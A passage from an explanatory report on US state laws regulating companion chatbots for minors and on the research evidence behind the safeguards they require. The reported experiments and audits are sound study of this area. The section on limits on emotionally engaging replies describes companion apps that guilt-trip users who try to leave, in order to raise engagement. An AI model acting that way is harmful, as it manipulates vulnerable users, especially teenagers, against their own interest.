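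The state would also need convincing evidence. The Supreme Court struck down California's video game law partly because studies had found a correlation between violent games and aggression but had not shown that the games caused the aggression. New York could face the same objection over flattery.

The state laws could also be challenged as vague. A law must tell people clearly enough what it prohibits, and courts apply this requirement more strictly when speech is involved. New York's ban on flattery is an obvious target because it doesn't define the term.

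Rules against manipulation are easier to defend if they regulate how a chatbot is designed. A law could forbid a company to train its chatbot to keep children talking as long as possible, without banning any particular statements. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit refused to block most of California's limits on addictive social media feeds, and doubted that every personalized feed expresses a message. The comparison is imperfect because a feed selects posts, while a chatbot writes the words. A court would still have to decide whether Washington's ban on making a child feel guilty about leaving a conversation regulates a sales technique or speech.

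### Why has nobody challenged a chatbot law?

As of early December 2026, no known lawsuit sought to strike down a companion chatbot law. The cases over Colorado's AI Act and Minnesota's nudification ban involve other kinds of AI regulation, and NetChoice's cases mostly concern social media.

One likely reason is timing, since only California's SB 243, New York's 2025 law and Hawaii's law were in force. Complying with these laws is also fairly cheap, because displaying a notice costs less than fighting a state in court. A company that sued to avoid giving suicidal users a hotline number would also get bad publicity. OpenAI had publicly supported the stricter California law.

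New York's chatbot law on minors takes effect on January 1, 2027. NetChoice filed its recent suits over warning labels in the months before those laws' deadlines, so a challenge to the chatbot law could also come in the months before it takes effect. A company would have a stronger reason to sue over New York's law than over California's, because New York forbids ordinary replies and allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

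A challenger probably couldn't defeat the whole law, but might not need to. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court made it harder to strike down an entire statute on free speech grounds. The challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. New York's twelve prohibitions include bans on sexual material and on encouraging users to hide chats from other people, which are easier to defend than the ban on opinions. A judge could block the rules on opinions and flattery and leave those other bans in force.

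## Is there evidence that the required safeguards work?

States that have to defend their chatbot laws in court may need to show that the safeguards help people, and so far there is little evidence that they do. No known trial has tested the most common safeguard, a reminder that the chatbot is not human, and two researchers think it could hurt lonely users. The evidence is stronger for limits on chatbots that act like friends. In a large British trial, such chatbots made people more attached without improving their wellbeing.

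### How many people use chatbots for company?

In November 2026, Gallup, working with a research lab at Boston Children's Hospital, published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% of respondents had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice.

Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, but this doesn't show that the AI made them lonely. Lonely teenagers may turn to chatbots for company, or chatbots may take up time they would have spent with friends. Something else, such as a move to a new school, may also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. Gallup's researchers said their findings could not show which explanation was right.

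Most of the young people with AI companions had at least one strong in-person friendship. About 93% of everyone surveyed had one, so even if all the others used AI companions, nearly four in five companion users would still have had one.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found that 33% had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, though only 8% did so weekly. Most of these users turned to general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used AI built for companionship. A law that covered only companion apps would miss most of this use.

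### Does talking to a chatbot make people lonelier?

Randomized trials answer this question better than surveys because they assign the treatment at random, which should make the groups alike in other ways.

In the best-known trial, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). They varied whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Neither had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

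People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes. But the amount of use was not randomly assigned, so this result has the same weakness as Gallup's. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) describes a larger French trial that made that comparison. The researchers asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the other group carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate more dinners alone. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). With that many people, even a small average change can be statistically clear,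 so most of them may not have noticed a difference.

The instructions may also have changed how people used AI. In a 28-day ChatGPT trial reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), emotional support made up 43% of conversations when researchers assigned personal topics, but less than 10% when people could talk about anything. People told to confide in a chatbot every day may react differently from people who want to.

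In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. One group stopped for two weeks and the other for one day, while a browser extension blocked the sites. The two-week group became slightly less lonely and saw more people in person. Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

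The drop in loneliness was about a tenth of a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the effect on people with an AI companion could be larger, smaller or different in kind.

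Other experiments found that chatbots can ease loneliness. In one experiment from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), a single 15-minute conversation with an empathetic chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Another experiment found benefits over a week of daily chats.

The benefit may not last, or may not be specific to chatbots. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which 296 new university students spent two weeks texting another student, texting a supportive chatbot or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) adds that the chatbot improved students' mood more than the journal did. *AI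 Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the comparison slightly favored the human partners, because the students had met them briefly beforehand.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared the companion app Replika with word games over 21 days and found no significant effect on loneliness. Hedrih (2026) reports on a year-long study of adults in four countries, which suggests that loneliness and chatbot companionship may each increase the other, but the researchers observed participants' chatbot use rather than assigning it.

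A chatbot can probably cheer someone up for an evening without making them any less lonely a month later. These trials mostly involved adults and students from the general population, so they can't rule out severe harm to a few vulnerable teenagers, which the families allege in their lawsuits.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Most companion chatbot laws require some notice that the user is talking to AI, and many require the operator to repeat it. Legislators seem to assume that people are less likely to grow attached if they remember their companion is a machine.

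Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, dispute this in a February 2026 opinion paper, which UW-Milwaukee summarizes in *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They argue that people in relationships with chatbots usually know that the chatbot is not human and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or tell others at school, and confiding tends to deepen attachment.

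A reminder could also do harm. If a chatbot is the only thing that makes a person feel less alone, an hourly message that it isn't human may make that person feel worse. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that a reminder could encourage suicidal thoughts in a user who wants to join the chatbot in its own world. They point to one young person's final message, which expressed that wish.

The first part of their argument is convincing, since reminding users of a fact they already know is unlikely to change much. The warning about suicide is more speculative, because one message is not enough to show that a reminder causes suicidal thoughts. Their paper is not a trial of reminders, so the harm could be common, rare or imaginary.

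An opinion piece in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders in emotionally sensitive conversations, and for a handover to human support when a user shows signs of risk. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders could do the most damage in those conversations, and they want researchers to find out when to pause them.

A notice might correct some users' mistaken beliefs, but the usual wording may not. Kirk and colleagues found that people who spent a month with a friendlier chatbot became somewhat more likely to believe that AI is conscious. A person can know that a chatbot is not human and still think it has feelings. "I am an AI and do not have feelings" would address that belief better than "I am not human", though it could be more upsetting.

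A company could test this by randomly assigning users reminders with different wordings or intervals and comparing their loneliness and chatbot use a month later. In New York, it couldn't lawfully include a group with no reminders, but it could compare the legal minimum with more frequent reminders.

### Break prompts and time limits

A break prompt suggests that the user stop but, unlike a time limit, doesn't force them to. Research on gambling suggests that such prompts may have little effect. In 2015, Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths compared two pop-up messages that appeared on a gambling website after 1,000 slot machine games in a row. About 0.7% of players stopped after a plain message, and 1.4% stopped after a more detailed one.

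The gambling result is a reason not to expect much from a message that users can dismiss with one tap, though a teenager may be easier to interrupt in a conversation than in a game.

A prompt that appears after three hours may help a teenager who chats all night, but it won't reach someone who forms an attachment in short daily visits. Some participants in the British trial became attached to a chatbot they talked to for only five to ten minutes each weekday.

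The trial by Zhao and colleagues gives some support for time limits, because people who stopped using AI spent more time with others. But giving up AI for two weeks is much more drastic than California's coming default limit of two hours a day for children. There was also no sign that people who used AI for longer each day benefited more from stopping. The benefit depended more on how many months or years they had been using ChatGPT. This weakens the case for a rule based on daily hours, though the participants were not children and few of them used AI mainly for company.

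### Crisis referrals

A crisis referral helps only if the chatbot recognizes the danger and replies suitably, and the user then contacts the service. Researchers have tested parts of this process.

In 2025, a team led by Ryan McBain at the research organization RAND asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times per chatbot. Clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question. ChatGPT and Claude answered the safest questions and refused to answer the most dangerous ones directly, but the chatbots did not reliably distinguish between intermediate levels of risk. The study tested 2024 models, and newer ones may do better. Single questions are also easier to judge than a conversation in which the user hints at suicide over several hours.

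In October 2025, OpenAI reported that, in its own test, an updated version of GPT-5 responded as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose the conversations and defined a good response, so an outside test could give a different figure. The 9% failure rate applies to deliberately difficult conversations, not to ordinary use.

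Whether people act on a referral depends partly on what it contains. Adam Jaroszewski and colleagues tested this in 2019 on Koko, a peer support app that used software to look for posts by people who might be in crisis. One group received a standard list of crisis services. The other group also answered questions about what might stop them from calling and received a reply to those concerns. The second group was 23% more likely to report using a crisis service.

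This suggests that a chatbot could do better than display a phone number, for instance by asking whether the user is afraid that a call will bring the police. Oregon's requirement for further intervention allows this. The Koko trial does not show how much a plain referral helps, because everyone in it got one.

### Why most parental alerts could be false

Suicidal planning is rare among all users, so even an accurate detector will raise many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.15% of 1,000,000 users show signs of suicidal planning, and that a hypothetical detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

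| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows signs of suicidal planning | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Does not | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are correct, or about 12%.

The 0.15% matches OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users who have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 700 million weekly users, that is over a million people each week. OpenAI cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to measure. Its estimate covers users of all ages, so the rate among teenagers could be higher or lower.

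For a hotline referral, it is good enough if 12% of the people who see the number need it, because the other 88% are only briefly annoyed. An alert to a parent can do much more harm. A frightened parent may punish the child, search their phone or learn something the child wanted to keep private, such as their sexuality. A parent who has had two false alarms may also ignore a third alert.

Some false alerts would still be useful, because a teenager who is not planning suicide may be very unhappy. But the wording of an alert should reflect how often alerts are wrong. "Our software noticed messages that worried us, and it is often wrong" is more accurate than "Your child is in danger".

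A company can reduce false alarms by making the software stricter about whom it flags. If the software wrongly flagged only 0.1% of users who aren't at risk and still caught 90% of those who are, about 57% of its flags would be correct. But stricter software usually misses more at-risk users. If it caught only 60% of them, it would miss 600 instead of 150, and fewer than half of its flags would be correct.

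The company can also have people check each flag before alerting a parent, as OpenAI has said it does. If reviewers dismissed 95% of the false flags but also 10% of the true ones, the company would send about 1,714 alerts, and about 71% of them would be correct. But reviewers would read the private conversations of more than 11,000 people, most of whom were never in danger.

Schools have had similar trouble with software that scans students' accounts. In 2025, the Associated Press examined more than 1,200 incidents that the monitoring program Gaggle had flagged in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials considered almost two-thirds of them to be nothing serious. Gaggle looks for more than suicide risk, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often chatbot safeguards raise false alarms.

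For these reasons, letting operators choose between alerting a linked parent and offering the child a crisis line, as Adam's Law does, is easier to defend than requiring them to alert a parent after every flag. The law also applies only to a "credible and imminent threat", which should prevent many false alerts. But such threats are even rarer than signs of planning, so the software would have to be very accurate or leave much of the work to human reviewers.

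### Age estimation

Protections for minors work only if the operator can tell who is a minor. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs that estimate age from a photo of a face. On a large set of visa photos, the best program was off by about three years on average.

A program that estimates age can tell a 10-year-old from a 30-year-old, but it will often confuse a 17-year-old with a 19-year-old. A company can compensate by asking everyone who looks younger than 25 for further proof. This catches more teenagers, but it also forces many people in their early twenties to show identification to use the adult version.

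Some chatbot companies estimate age from what people write and when they write it. Accuracy results for face scans don't apply to this method. A company that uses it should publish two error rates: the share of minors it treats as adults and the share of adults it treats as minors. A single accuracy figure can be high even if the program misses every minor. For example, if 10% of users were minors, a program that called everyone an adult would be right 90% of the time.

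### Limits on emotionally engaging replies

Several laws restrict chatbots that flatter minors, simulate romance or claim to have feelings. The trial by Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute comes closest to testing these limits.

The researchers made five versions of one language model, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, simulated emotions, described experiences they could not have had and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers set the warmth by adjusting the model's internal calculations, so they could vary it in small steps and participants could not easily change it through conversation. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

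People who had one of the warmer versions felt more attached than people with the colder versions. On scales of 0 to 100, they were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and felt 10 points better understood. As the weeks went by, they found the warm versions less engaging but became more interested in having an AI companion in the future. At the end of the month, the two groups' emotional and social health was about the same.

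The researchers also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that can signal dependence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, it was one more for every 11 people. The pattern is based on participants' ratings and is not a diagnosis.

The trial supports limits on simulated emotion if the aim is to prevent dependence. It gives less support to the idea that the limits will make people happier, because participants' health was no better with the colder versions than with the warmer ones. Teenagers may respond more strongly, but the trial tested only adults. It also used a model from 2024.

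Participants became most attached to moderately warm versions, since they found the warmest one off-putting. The typical model from 2025 was already close to that level of warmth. A law that banned only extreme behavior, such as declarations of love, could therefore leave in place the friendly tone that attaches people most. The coldest version also had a drawback, as 16% of the participants who chose to say goodbye to it at the end felt worse afterward, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

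The trial gives little support for limits on memory, which are in both Adam's Law and New York's law on minors. Some participants' chatbots could remember earlier conversations, and this mostly made no difference. The trial lasted a month, which may be too short to see the effect of a chatbot that knows someone's whole life story. Memory also raises privacy concerns that the trial did not address.

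The evidence is better for a ban on guilt-tripping users who want to leave. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and two co-authors examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps and found that the chatbots responded manipulatively to roughly four in ten, for example by making the user feel guilty. In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. One of the apps, made for wellness, did not use these tactics, so a company can evidently build a companion without them.

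Washington's law already forbids chatbots from feigning distress when a minor wants to leave, and *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) recommends a similar rule for designers. The experiments show that the tactic keeps people chatting, which is what Washington wants to prevent, but not that banning it improves teenagers' mental health.

### Do companies comply?

A safeguard that works in a trial can still fail if a company installs it badly or never installs it. The first referral counts under California's SB 243 are due in July 2027, but they will not show how often a chatbot failed to give a referral when it should have. The first independent audits under Adam's Law are not due until 2029. A lawsuit such as the one over PolyBuzz may expose a failure sooner, but one family's experience can't show how often a chatbot fails.

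Outsiders can already check whether companies comply with some of the duties in the three states whose laws are in force. Anyone can look for a crisis protocol on a California operator's website, or chat for three hours in New York and see whether the reminder appears. A tester can also send messages that express suicidal thoughts and record the replies. Each message should be sent many times, because a chatbot may answer the same message differently. Some should be sent late in long conversations, where OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable.

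Finding out how many real users at risk a detector misses is much harder, because someone would have to read conversations that the software did not flag. In the illustrative example, 150 of the 988,665 unflagged users are at risk, so an auditor who picked users at random would have to read the chats of about 6,600 people to find one. Starting with conversations that the software almost flagged would be quicker, but it could miss people in whose messages the software detected no sign of risk.
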